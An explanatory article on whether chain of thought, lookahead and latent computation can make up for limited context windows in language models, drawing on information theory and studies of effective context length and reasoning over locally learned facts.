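# Lookahead and chain of thought as a substitute for longer context in language models, and when extra computation stops helping

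## What a language model can see and what it can compute before it answers

A language model is a program that takes in text and estimates what text comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies by repeating this estimate, one small piece of text at a time. For each estimate, the model can take only so much text into account and do only so much computation. Since 2024, developers have trained models to write long passages of reasoning before they answer, which greatly loosens the limit on computation. Whether this reasoning can also make up for the limit on text is harder to say and depends on what exactly the model lacks.

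### Tokens, layers and attention

Language models read text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) reports between four and five characters per token in English web text. One model in the study, OLMo 2 1B from the Allen Institute for AI, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens.

The model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. OLMo 2 1B has sixteen layers and uses 2,048 numbers per token. The versions of the lists inside the stack are called hidden states. One pass through the stack, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software then draws a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer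 text.

Information moves between positions in the text by attention. At each position a layer computes a query, which works roughly like a search request, and a key, which works like a label for what that position has to offer. Comparing one query with all the keys gives each key a score $s_i$, and the layer turns the scores into weights:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Scores of 3, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The position then receives a mixture of what the other positions hold, in those proportions. Because the weights sum to 1, tokens that resemble the relevant token take weight away from it. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) measured this effect, called score dilution, in five small models.

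The context window is the text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account when it produces the next token. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the far larger body of text used in training. The question, any attached documents, the earlier conversation and the reply in progress all have to fit in the window. Most of the company's 2026 models have windows of a million tokens in its chat application, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. A million tokens would then be about 2,500 pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that in the standard design, doubling the length of the input quadruples the resources needed, because the model compares every query with every key.

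### Why one forward pass allows only so many steps

Each position reads only what the layer below has produced, so a result can feed into a further result at most once per layer. In a model with sixteen layers, a chain of dependent steps can be no longer than sixteen layers can compute. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a circuit that a longer input makes wider, with more positions working in parallel, but no deeper. A wide, shallow circuit is good at many tasks, including counting, but bad at procedures in which every step needs the previous step's result.

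Finding the final order of five cards after a list of rearrangements requires, as far as anyone knows, working through the moves more or less in sequence. He and colleagues trained small transformers (the standard design of language model, here mostly with four layers) on a mathematical version of this task, with lists of 8 to 128 moves. Models that learned to write down the running result after every move solved lists of every length. Models that had to answer at once did well only on short lists, though those with more layers could handle longer ones. Writing helps because each written token goes back in as input, so a model that writes $T$ tokens gets $T$ forward passes in a row, each of which can build on the last.

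There is also a theorem to this effect, set out in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026). A transformer with $L$ layers cannot apply $L$ functions one after another to an input of $n$ tokens if its "bandwidth" (attention heads times numbers per head times bits of precision) is no more than $n^{2^{-4L}}$. For a single layer and a million tokens, that threshold is about 2.4, and it shrinks with more layers. Real models have bandwidths in the thousands, so the theorem describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, and the experiments are a better guide to models of practical size.

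### Three ways to compute more before answering

Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and can then read back. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) formally defines it as a process in which the model runs on the input, appends the token it produces, and runs again on the extended sequence. This repeats for a set number of rounds, and the last few tokens are the answer.

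Lookahead means considering possible future tokens when choosing the next one. A program can have the model write several continuations and compare where they lead before choosing the next token. Lookahead can also happen inside the model's hidden states, if these already carry information about tokens several positions ahead.

Latent computation adds processing in the hidden states without producing meaningful text. Some designs send the hidden states through the same layers again. *Thoughtbubbles* (2025) describes a design that does the extra processing in parallel, whereas chain of thought has to proceed token by token.

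By themselves, these methods only rework the text already in the window and what the model retains from training. They don't fetch text from outside the window, which limits what they can add.

### The effective window

The effective window is the part of the context window that a model uses reliably on a given task, and it may be far smaller than the full window. *RULER* (2024), an early set of tests, found an effective window of under 4,000 tokens for LWM, a model with a claimed window of a million. But LWM still averaged 83.4 out of 100 on the set's retrieval tasks at 128,000 tokens, down from 92.5 at 4,000. The size of the effective window depends on what score the tester requires and which tasks are included.

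The research group Epoch AI estimated the input length at which models fall below 80% accuracy, using data up to June 2025 from one test of following a story and one of picking the right passage out of a long conversation. Llama 4 Scout, which has a nominal window of ten million tokens, fell below 80% at about 460 tokens. The June release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a window of one million, stayed above 80% up to about 877,000. The Gemini estimate is somewhat doubtful because it comes from fitting a straight line to scores, the story test stopped at 192,000 tokens, and the estimates for three releases of the same model earlier that spring were between 14,000 and 123,000. When the passage had seven decoys instead of one, even the June release scored above 80% only on inputs of 8,000 tokens.

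Newer models do better, but unevenly, and a model's effective window depends on the task. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored 26 models over a range of input lengths, first up to 128,000 tokens and then up to a million. With the longer range, Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score fell from 85 to 50 and GPT-5.2's from 88 to 47, but both models scored about 98 over the full range at learning a task from examples in the input. By contrast, *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found models that recalled facts almost perfectly at 512,000 tokens but did far worse at keeping track of changes. Length sometimes does little measurable harm. On the reasoning problems of *GraphNIAH* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44% from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's drop from 71% to 60% was not statistically significant.

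### Four meanings of "beyond the window"

People use the phrase loosely, for at least four different predicaments.

The model may never have received the text it needs to answer a question. For example, someone might forward only the last message of an email thread and ask what price the customer agreed to, when the price is three messages earlier. This also happens routinely in long conversations. According to Anthropic, chat interfaces can drop the oldest text to make room for new text, and a feature called compaction replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary.

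A model may also fail to use text reliably when the text is in its window. A tenant uploads a 300-page lease and asks who pays for a new boiler. The answer is in a clause on page 212, but the model follows the general rule about repairs on page 9. Even finding the right clause may not be enough. In one comparison, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy was 24.2% lower on long inputs than on short ones, although retrieval had held up.

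A different gap comes from training, because a model learns from many separate documents. Suppose one document names the owner of a village bakery, another gives her birthplace, and none contains both facts. To answer where the bakery's owner was born, the model must combine the two.

Finally, a chain of thought can run out of room because it shares the context window with the question. Anthropic counts thinking tokens towards the window's limit, and caps a single response from Claude Fable 5 at 128,000 tokens.

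Extra computation may help in some of these cases and be useless in others. Rereading the last email more carefully will not reveal the price, though the wording may support a guess. The bakery question requires no new text if the model has retained both facts.

### How much distant text is worth

If the last few lines always settled what comes next, a model with a short window would predict as well as one with a long window. One can test this by measuring how well a model predicts as it receives more of the preceding text. The usual measure is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-two logarithms, log loss is measured in bits. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one half has a log loss of one bit, and a model that gave it one eighth has a log loss of three bits. Scheibner and colleagues call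 the average log loss the code length, since it is also the number of bits per token needed to store the text using the model's predictions.

The conditional entropy is a property of the language itself. It is the average uncertainty about the next character that remains for someone who has the preceding $N$ characters and predicts from them as well as possible. If a detective story has reached the words "and the murderer was" and the last page leaves four suspects equally likely, the uncertainty is two bits. If an earlier chapter clears two of them, a reader who has that chapter too has only one bit of uncertainty. No model can achieve an average code length below the conditional entropy, so the code length is an upper bound on the conditional entropy.

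In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated this quantity by having people guess the next letter of a text, and he took his results to mean that it levels off after about 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues repeated the test with four language models: OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained themselves. The texts came from nine collections, including web pages, Wikipedia, BBC news, stories and poems. For the main comparison, they measured how the average code length changed as the preceding text grew, using 30,000 stretches of web text, most of them 4,096 tokens long.

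It was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly, so the decline is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. Wikipedia articles behaved similarly. Poems were harder to predict and seemed to reach a plateau, although that may be because the models were trained on little poetry. About half of the decline in the model's own uncertainty came from a growing share of tokens that became almost perfectly predictable, and the rest came from a slight general improvement.

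A falling upper bound does not strictly prove that the entropy itself is falling, so it helps that Scheibner and colleagues also ran a check without a language model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance, and found weak but real correlations between characters thousands of positions apart. So distant text does matter, at least on this scale. But 10,000 characters are only about 2,000 tokens, or 0.2% of a million-token window, and the curves do not cover the other 2,495 pages.

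*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) suggests that the decline is slow because a predictor gradually learns the habits peculiar to a document, its "grammar" in a broad sense. New habits appear less and less often as the text goes on, so the predictor learns a little less from each further page. De Giuli fitted a formula based on this idea to the published curves. If the idea is right, distant text partly supplies general knowledge of what sort of document this is. A short summary might preserve much of that knowledge, but it may not preserve a specific detail such as a price in an old email.

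These curves describe averages for models that handle a few thousand tokens comfortably. For a given model more text can also be worse. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, split the loss at context length $l$ into two parts:

$$\text{loss}(l) = \text{best possible loss}(l) + \text{the model's own excess}(l)$$

The best possible loss falls as the context length $l$ grows, because a perfect predictor can always ignore what it does not need. The excess, which is the model's loss above that best, rises because a longer input is harder to exploit in full. Small six-layer models trained on 200 to 750 million tokens of web text had a best context length for each amount of training data. Predictions got worse beyond that length, and the best length grew with more data. The specific lengths will not carry over to large models, but the split between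 best possible loss and excess does. Extra computation could reduce only the excess, since the best possible loss depends only on the text the model has received.

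## Why thinking cannot add information but can improve a prediction

Someone who hears that a playing card is red can rule out spades and clubs, but they cannot work out whether it is a heart or a diamond, however long they think. Likewise, a language model cannot determine by thinking what its context window leaves undetermined. Yet thinking often improves a model's answers, and information theory can explain both facts.

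### The redundancy argument

Let $W$ be the text in the window, $C$ the chain of thought, and $Y$ the thing to predict, which may be the next token of a document or the correct answer to a question. The model produces $C$ from $W$, its weights (the numbers set by training), and the random draws that pick each token. The weights were fixed before the question came up, so they are the same whatever $Y$ turns out to be, and the random draws are unrelated to $Y$. $C$ therefore gives no additional information about $Y$ to someone who already has $W$ and the weights.

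Two quantities make this exact. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ in bits, and the mutual information $I(Y;W) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid W)$ is the amount by which $W$ reduces it. The suit of a random card has an entropy of two bits, and as Chodrow (2019) notes in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, learning the colour halves that. The conclusion of the argument is that for someone who has $W$, the chain of thought reduces the uncertainty by nothing:

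$$I(Y; C \mid W) = 0, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad H(Y \mid W, C) = H(Y \mid W)$$

A well-known theorem, the data processing inequality, follows in one step. The total information that $W$ and $C$ carry about $Y$ is the same in whichever order one counts it:

$$I(Y;W) + I(Y;C \mid W) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;W \mid C)$$

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(Y;C) \le I(Y;W)$. Anything a program computes from a text contains at most as much information about the outcome as the text itself.

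This limit holds however long or good the reasoning is. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that it also holds for repeated rounds of reflection and for any number of sampled answers. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies the argument to software that diagnoses pupils' mistakes in algebra. Suppose a pupil writes that $3^2$ is 6. The pupil may be multiplying the base by the exponent, or may double any number that has an exponent. A chain of thought about this one answer cannot add to what is already known about how common each mistake is. Asking for $3^3$ would distinguish the two, since the first mistake gives 9 and the second gives 6.

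### The part of the loss that thinking can reduce

Most predictors have an average log loss above the floor set by the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid W)$. Write $p$ for the true probabilities of the possible outcomes given the window, and $q$ for the probabilities a model assigns. The model's expected log loss splits exactly in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(Y \mid W)\right] = H(Y \mid W) + \mathbb{E}\left[D(p \,\|\, q)\right], \qquad D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y \mid W) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid W)}{q(y \mid W)}$$

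The quantity $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits a predictor needs when it uses $q$ and the truth is $p$. By Gibbs' inequality, it is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. This is the exact form of the split that Shi and colleagues used for context length.

A chain of thought can change $q$ but not $p$, because $C$ carries no further information about $Y$. Thinking can therefore lower the excess but not the conditional entropy. If a model's probabilities are already right, the excess is zero, so thinking is redundant, and any thought that changes those probabilities raises the expected loss. The change may lead to a lucky guess on one occasion, but the added loss on others will outweigh the gain.

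The excess can arise at different points inside a model. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the data processing inequality three times to follow information from the world to the output. Some information never enters the input, some is lost when the model turns the input into hidden states, and some is lost between the hidden states and the answer. Thinking may repair losses inside the model, but it cannot supply context that was missing from the input.

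### Two digits

Suppose the context window contains the numbers 4,738 and 9,264, and the model must predict the thousands digit of their product. The product is 43,892,832, so the digit is 2. A model that cannot do the multiplication in one forward pass can hardly do better than assign each digit a probability of one tenth, which gives a loss of $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits.

Suppose a user gives the last digit of a randomly generated locker code early in a long conversation, and the chat software later drops that message. If the user then asks for the digit, the model can again do no better than assign a probability of one tenth to each possibility. The loss is again 3.32 bits, but this time because the message containing the digit is no longer in the context.

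| | Digit of the product | Digit of the locker code |
|---|---|---|
| In the window | both numbers | nothing about the digit |
| Lowest possible loss | 0 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Excess of an evenly spread direct answer | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Loss after faultless thinking | 0 bits | 3.32 bits |

Thinking can recover everything in the first case but nothing in the second, where it can also make the prediction worse. If a chain of thought leads the model to give the digit 7 a probability of 0.91 and each other digit 0.01, the model's expected loss rises to about 6 bits.

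The loss of a direct answer is 3.32 bits in both cases, so it does not distinguish them. To tell them apart, we have to let the model think, or restore the missing text, and see whether the loss falls.

Experiments on multiplication fit this account. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that the models it tested needed a chain of thought to multiply multi-digit numbers, but kept most of this ability when the chain contained only the intermediate results. When the researchers replaced some of those results with random values, the later steps and the final answer usually changed to match, though on easy subproblems the models sometimes took shortcuts that did not use the changed values. The intermediate results add no information to the two original numbers, but they help because the model could not compute them all at once.

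### Where new information can come in

The argument assumes fixed weights and a fixed window, and both assumptions need care.

The weights hold much information that the window lacks, such as the two facts behind the bakery question. The model's floor is therefore the conditional entropy given both the window and the weights. Thinking can help the model combine such facts, as an experiment with artificial networks of linked variables shows. But the weights cannot contain facts that arose after training, such as the locker code. Choi and colleagues state in their proof that the weights may encode the general rules of a situation but not the particular facts of a case drawn later.

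When a model searches a database, opens a file or asks the user a question, the reply adds new information to its context, so the earlier limit on its prediction accuracy no longer applies. Choi and colleagues show how much one added line can help. In their test, a software agent has permission to export some data. In one version, the permission depends entirely on a grant to the agent's manager, while in the other the agent also has a grant directly from the organisation. The organisation then revokes the manager's grant, so the export must stop in the first version and may go ahead in the second. Four models with public weights received extracts of the event history, at most 256 tokens long, and got both versions right in no more than 2 of 16 pairs. When the extract also included a trusted ruling on the current request, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. The ruling effectively gave the answer,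 so this doesn't test reasoning, but it does show that the models could use the information once they had it.

Rereading belongs with tools if the text has left the window, as it does after compaction. Suppose the original conversation settles $m$ independent yes-or-no matters, each equally likely to go either way. The summary retains $b$ bits of information about them, and only afterwards does someone pick one of the matters at random and ask about it. Choi and colleagues prove that the error rate $\varepsilon$ of any answer based on the summary satisfies

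$$h(\varepsilon) \ge 1 - \frac{b}{m}, \qquad h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

for error rates up to one half. A summary that retains half of the information leads to errors on at least 11% of questions, and one that retains nine tenths to errors on at least 1.3%. More thinking may bring a clumsy reader of the summary closer to these minimums but never below them. Going back to the original text removes them. A summary does no harm at all only if it is what statisticians call sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything in the original that bears on the prediction, a condition that *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) states for forecasts in general.

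Rereading text that is still in the window adds no information in the mathematical sense, but it can help if the model did not take everything in the first time. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) analyzes this for systems in which several copies of a model pass messages to one another. The messages derive from the full context, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does. But a single model may in practice work from a degraded version of the context, with parts overlooked or obscured by irrelevant material. The data processing inequality does not determine whether the messages contain more or less information about the answer than that degraded version, so a carefully filtered message can be more useful than a long text that the model reads badly.

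When the context is short and clean, passing messages between models should bring no advantage. Tran and Kiela compared single-model and multi-model systems on questions that require several facts, using four language models and equal budgets of thinking tokens. At 500 thinking tokens, the single model averaged 39.0% and a chain of models working in sequence averaged 37.6%. The chain led only at 100 tokens, by 36.4% to 29.0%, but that budget was too small for either system to reason usefully. At every larger budget, the single model was best or statistically tied for best.

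### Usable information

Ordinary mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn. Such an observer can work out the product digit from the two factors, and can learn as much from an encrypted message as from the plain text if the key can in principle be worked out. Mutual information is therefore a poor guide to what a real model can do with its input.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version that depends on the observer. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors available to the observer, for instance everything that a certain network can compute in one forward pass. The uncertainty that remains after seeing $X$ is the lowest expected log loss within this set, and usable information is the improvement that $X$ brings:

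$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $f[X]$ is the list of probabilities that the predictor $f$ gives after seeing $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest loss without any input. The set $\mathcal{V}$ must allow an observer to ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. If it contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information.

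With a restricted set of predictors, the data processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with a public key that everyone knows. Someone who can only read ordinary language learns almost nothing from the encrypted text but a good deal from the decrypted text. Decryption therefore creates usable information, even though it is only a computation on the encrypted text.

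The product digit works the same way. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the single forward passes of a model that cannot multiply in one pass. The two numbers alone then contain about 0 usable bits about the thousands digit, but adding a correctly written-out multiplication raises this to 3.32, because reading off a digit is easy. For the locker code, the figure is 0 both before and after thinking, since no rewriting of the window makes the digit easier to predict.

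He and colleagues found the same pattern in their rearrangement task. One version has sixty possible results, and the list determines which one is correct. On long lists, models that had to answer immediately were right about one time in sixty, so they extracted essentially none of the list's 5.9 bits of information about the result. Models that wrote out their steps fell to the same level when the researchers erased those steps. According to a theorem in the same paper, all of the step-by-step work happens in the chain, and a computation no deeper than a forward pass can read the answer from the completed chain.

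This is consistent with the redundancy argument, because the data processing inequality limits even the best conceivable observer, while usable information describes a particular limited one. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states that a wider range of procedures can make more of the information accessible, up to the total in the complete inputs. However, $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ refers to the best predictor in the set, which training may not have found, so a model can fail at something that one forward pass could do. Thinking may also compensate for that failure, as might better training.

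A computation can also be much harder in one direction than in the other. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible if they are large enough. Thinking can succeed only if the context window contains the information that determines the answer, and even then working it out may take too long.

### Epiplexity: structure and apparent randomness

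Usable information concerns one target and one input. A related question is how much a limited observer can learn from a whole body of data, and how much of the data will always look random to it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, answer it by looking for the shortest total description of the data $X$ among programs $P$ that run within a time limit $T$:

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

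The length of the best program, $|P^{*}|$, is the epiplexity, a measure of the structure the observer can find. The remaining term, the expected log loss under that program, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random. Both depend on the time limit.

Time-bounded entropy can be far higher than ordinary entropy, as pseudorandom generators show. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed, say 256 bits, into a long string, say a million bits, that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. The string's ordinary entropy is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines all of it. Assuming that secure generators exist, as most cryptographers believe, Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, a standard definition of efficient computation, the string's time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is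 close to zero. A model with the seed in its context window could in principle work out the next bit step by step, but if it had only the earlier output, it would face an infeasible search for the seed.

They also measured both quantities by training language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. Given a random row of 64 cells, the models had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces a regular pattern, they quickly learned to predict perfectly. Under rule 30 they made no progress, even though the starting row fully determines the result. Rule 54 was in between, and the loss kept falling slowly as the models found more structure. Applying rule 30 by hand takes only 64 × 48 = 3,072 simple updates. A model that could write out the intermediate rows would have a long but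 easy task, so the result looks random to these models because they have to answer immediately.

The order of the data also matters. Chess models that were given the final position and had to predict the moves ended up with a higher loss than models that were given the moves and had to predict the final position, but by this measure they also learned more structure. Epiplexity describes what training puts into the weights, so it does not directly measure how much thinking helps with a particular question. The estimates are also rough, and the simpler of the two methods typically gives values several times as large as the more rigorous one. But the measure explains how a model can learn something from text that a program computed from other text, even though the computation added no information in the ordinary sense.

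### How short a window can be on average

Even if thinking cannot reduce the prediction error caused by missing text, that error can be surprisingly small on average, as Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) prove in *Prediction with a Short Memory*.

Their main example is a hidden Markov model, a source that moves at random among $n$ hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Everything that the past reveals about the future passes through the current state, so past and future share at most $\log_2 n$ bits. Consider the best predictor that sees only the last $\ell$ symbols, and compare it with an ideal one that knows the source and has seen the entire past. The average excess loss of the short-window predictor is at most

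$$\frac{I}{\ell} \le \frac{\log_2 n}{\ell}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between past and future. To keep the excess below $\varepsilon$, a window of $\log_2 n / \varepsilon$ symbols is enough. With about a million hidden states and a permitted excess of 0.1 bits per symbol, that is 200 symbols, even if the source has dependencies that stretch over millions.

The proof relies on the idea that a predictor gains information when it predicts badly. Suppose a predictor starts in the middle of a sequence, without access to the earlier symbols. If it predicts a symbol much worse than the ideal predictor does, the difference must be due to the missing past, and the symbol that arrives reveals something about that past. The symbols can reveal at most $I$ bits about the past in total, so the predictor's total excess loss can never exceed $I$, however long it runs. Averaged over $\ell$ steps,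 the excess is at most $I/\ell$. A predictor with a sliding window of $\ell$ symbols always has at least as much context as one that started within the last $\ell$ steps, so the bound applies to it too.

For example, a source might endlessly repeat a fixed random sequence of a thousand bits. The last few dozen bits are enough to find the current position in the sequence and predict the next bit, but only if the predictor already has the sequence stored. A language model would have to store it in its weights.

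A short-window predictor can be hard to learn. The simplest method is to count what has followed each possible window, and with an alphabet of $d$ symbols there are $d^{\ell}$ windows. For 100 tokens from OLMo's vocabulary of about 100,000, that is roughly $10^{500}$, far more than any amount of text could cover. A better method might need less data, since about $n^2 + nd$ observations contain enough information to predict such a source accurately. But Sharan and colleagues show that for some sources, any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in $d$ needs on the order of $d^{\log n/\varepsilon}$ observations, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Their result assumes a conjecture that it is hard to tell random sets of logical constraints from sets with a planted solution. The difficult sources emit random symbols followed by bits computed from them by a hidden rule, so ordinary text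 may well be easier to learn. In terms of the earlier split, the short window adds little to the floor, but the excess can remain large if training has too little computation or data.

The average also hides the cases where distant text matters most. For example, a source might emit 990 random bits, repeat the first ten, and then start again with fresh bits. A predictor with a 900-bit window has an average excess of only 0.01 bits per symbol, but it does no better than chance on the ten repeated bits, while a predictor with a long enough window gets them all right. Thinking cannot help the first predictor, because the original ten bits are no longer in its window. Sharan and colleagues use a source of this kind to show that their bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

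A question about the locker code resembles the ten repeated bits because both are rare cases where the answer depends on something far back. Predicting the many easy tokens around it correctly does not make up for getting the answer wrong. Sharan and colleagues therefore read their theorem partly as a criticism of average loss, which gives a predictor much credit for common words such as "a" and "the". They suggest scoring predictors at selected points instead, much as a question-answering test does, or giving more weight to rarer words.

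It is also unclear how well the theorem applies to English, because the theorem is informative only if past and future text share a limited amount of information, and that amount may keep growing as texts get longer. The loss curves of Scheibner and colleagues were still falling at 10,000 characters, which is compatible with either a limit or continued growth.

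## Connecting facts that never appeared together in training

A model that has learned both facts behind the bakery question may still answer it badly, because it never saw the bakery and the birthplace together. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) proposed that chain of thought helps by bridging such gaps. A document usually covers a few closely related things, a property they call locality, so a model learns many short connections and few long ones during training.

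One example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's article on Paris describes the city's climate, but articles on countries rarely mention the climate of their capitals. A model that first writes that the capital of France is Paris splits the unfamiliar question into two familiar ones, about which city is France's capital and what the climate of Paris is.

### A chain of three variables

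Suppose that A, B and C can each be 0 or 1, and that A influences C only through B. A model has seen many samples of A with B and of B with C, but none of A with C. From these it has learned that

$$P(B{=}1 \mid A{=}1) = 0.9, \qquad P(C{=}1 \mid B{=}1) = 0.9, \qquad P(C{=}1 \mid B{=}0) = 0.1$$

To find out how likely C is to be 1 when A is 1, the model can go through both possible values of B:

$$P(C{=}1 \mid A{=}1) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

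A model that never saw A and C together in training tends to fall back on the overall rate of C when it answers directly. If C equals 1 in half of all cases, the model will answer 0.5. Its expected log loss is then 1 bit, compared with 0.68 bits for the correct answer of 0.82. Thinking can remove this excess loss of 0.32 bits, but an ideal predictor would answer 0.82 immediately.

A language model estimates this sum by sampling: it writes down a value for B, reads it back, and then estimates C. Nine times out of ten it writes that B is 1 and arrives at 0.9. Otherwise it arrives at 0.1. A single chain gives a noisy estimate, with an expected loss of 0.93 bits, only slightly better than the direct answer. The average over many chains approaches 0.82.

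### Why the detour reduces bias

Prystawski and colleagues proved a general version of this for chains $Y_1 \to Y_2 \to \dots \to Y_N$ of any length, in which each variable takes values from a finite set $\mathcal{X}$. The training samples contain only adjacent pairs, such as $Y_3$ with $Y_4$. The model $q$ minimises

$$R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q)$$

where $H(p,q)$ is the average log loss on the training data and $H(u,q)$ is the average log loss on sequences drawn uniformly at random. The second term, called entropy regularisation, discourages overconfidence. It also determines what the model predicts for pairs that never occur in training, since the first term does not cover them.

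For adjacent pairs both terms apply, and the best compromise is a mixture of the true probability and a uniform guess:

$$q^*(Y_{i+1} \mid Y_i) = \lambda\, p(Y_{i+1} \mid Y_i) + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

For all other pairs only the second term applies, so the direct answer is the uniform guess $1/|\mathcal{X}|$. Reasoning through the intermediate variables combines the mixtures for the individual steps into another mixture, whose weight on the truth, $\Lambda$, is the product of the steps' weights. The bias, meaning the error that remains after averaging over many chains, is therefore $1-\Lambda$ times the bias of the direct answer. In the example above, if each step has a weight of 0.9, reasoning through B gives 0.76, which is much closer to the true value of 0.82 than the direct answer of 0.5 is.

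The advantage shrinks as the chain grows, because the weights multiply. Ten steps with a weight of 0.9 each leave a weight of about 0.35 on the truth. The proof also assumes that, for each possible outcome of a step, the probabilities of reaching it from the different starting values add up to 1, as 0.9 and 0.1 do in the example. Prystawski and colleagues say they could relax this assumption for a model that falls back on overall rates instead of a uniform guess. Their transformers fell back on overall rates, but the theorem does not explain why.

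### The experiment with artificial networks

To test the idea on more complicated structures, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables connected by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend only on the variables whose arrows point to it. Each net had 100 variables, which could be 0 or 1, and 100 randomly placed arrows. The probabilities came from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so that the variables influenced each other fairly strongly. If the influences had been weak, the variables' overall rates would have been nearly correct estimates, and reasoning would have improved them little.

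In each of 100 candidate nets, the researchers chose 25 pairs of variables that had no arrow between them but carried a lot of information about each other. They kept the ten nets in which these pairs were most informative and generated a million samples from each. To hold the pairs out of training, they removed one member of the pair from any training sample that would have included both.

Each sample listed variables and their values, such as "X17=0" and "X92=0". In the local condition, a sample covered a randomly chosen variable and its neighbours within a few arrows, with each variable left out one time in five. In one control condition, called fully observed, samples contained nearly all the variables. In the other, called wrongly local, samples contained small groups based on the arrows of a different net, so the variables in a sample often had little to do with each other.

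The main model had ten layers and about 33 million parameters, and training covered 922 million tokens. In the test, the model received the value of one variable from a held-out pair and had to estimate the probability that the other was 1. There were four ways to do this:

- In direct prediction, the model gave the probability immediately.
- In scaffolded generation, the researchers named the variables that connect the two, and the model first filled in their values.
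- In free generation, the model chose which variables to write down and continued until it reached the target.
- In the control, the model filled in an equal number of irrelevant variables.

For the last three methods, the researchers averaged the estimates from ten chains. They scored each method by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimated and true probabilities. An estimate of 0.5 when the truth is 0.82 has a squared error of about 0.10.

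When the training data had the correct local structure, scaffolded and free generation were both significantly more accurate than direct prediction. Prystawski and colleagues call this difference the reasoning gap. Generating steps through irrelevant variables worked no better than answering directly, so the benefit did not come from the extra tokens alone.

| Training data | Error of direct answers for strongly related pairs seen together | Benefit of reasoning for held-out pairs |
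|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.003–0.004 | large |
| Fully observed | 0.013 | little |
| Wrongly local | 0.052–0.056 | little |

Reasoning was redundant when two variables had often appeared together in training. The model's direct estimate then had a squared error of 0.003 to 0.004, which put it typically within about 0.06 of the true probability and left almost nothing to correct. When the training data had the wrong local structure, the model had not learned reliable connections between variables, so it had no good steps to combine.

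The result for fully observed data is less obvious, since the held-out pairs never appeared together there either. One possible explanation is that a model that usually sees dozens of other values gets little practice at predicting from just one or two.

Free generation worked about as well as scaffolded generation, even though nobody told the model which variables to use. In the local condition, 70% of its chains included a set of variables that blocked every path of influence between the given variable and the target, compared with 34% in the wrongly local condition. A model trained on local data thus seems to learn both the individual connections and which variable to bring up next. Many of the chains were long and wandering, but within each condition their length had little relation to their accuracy.

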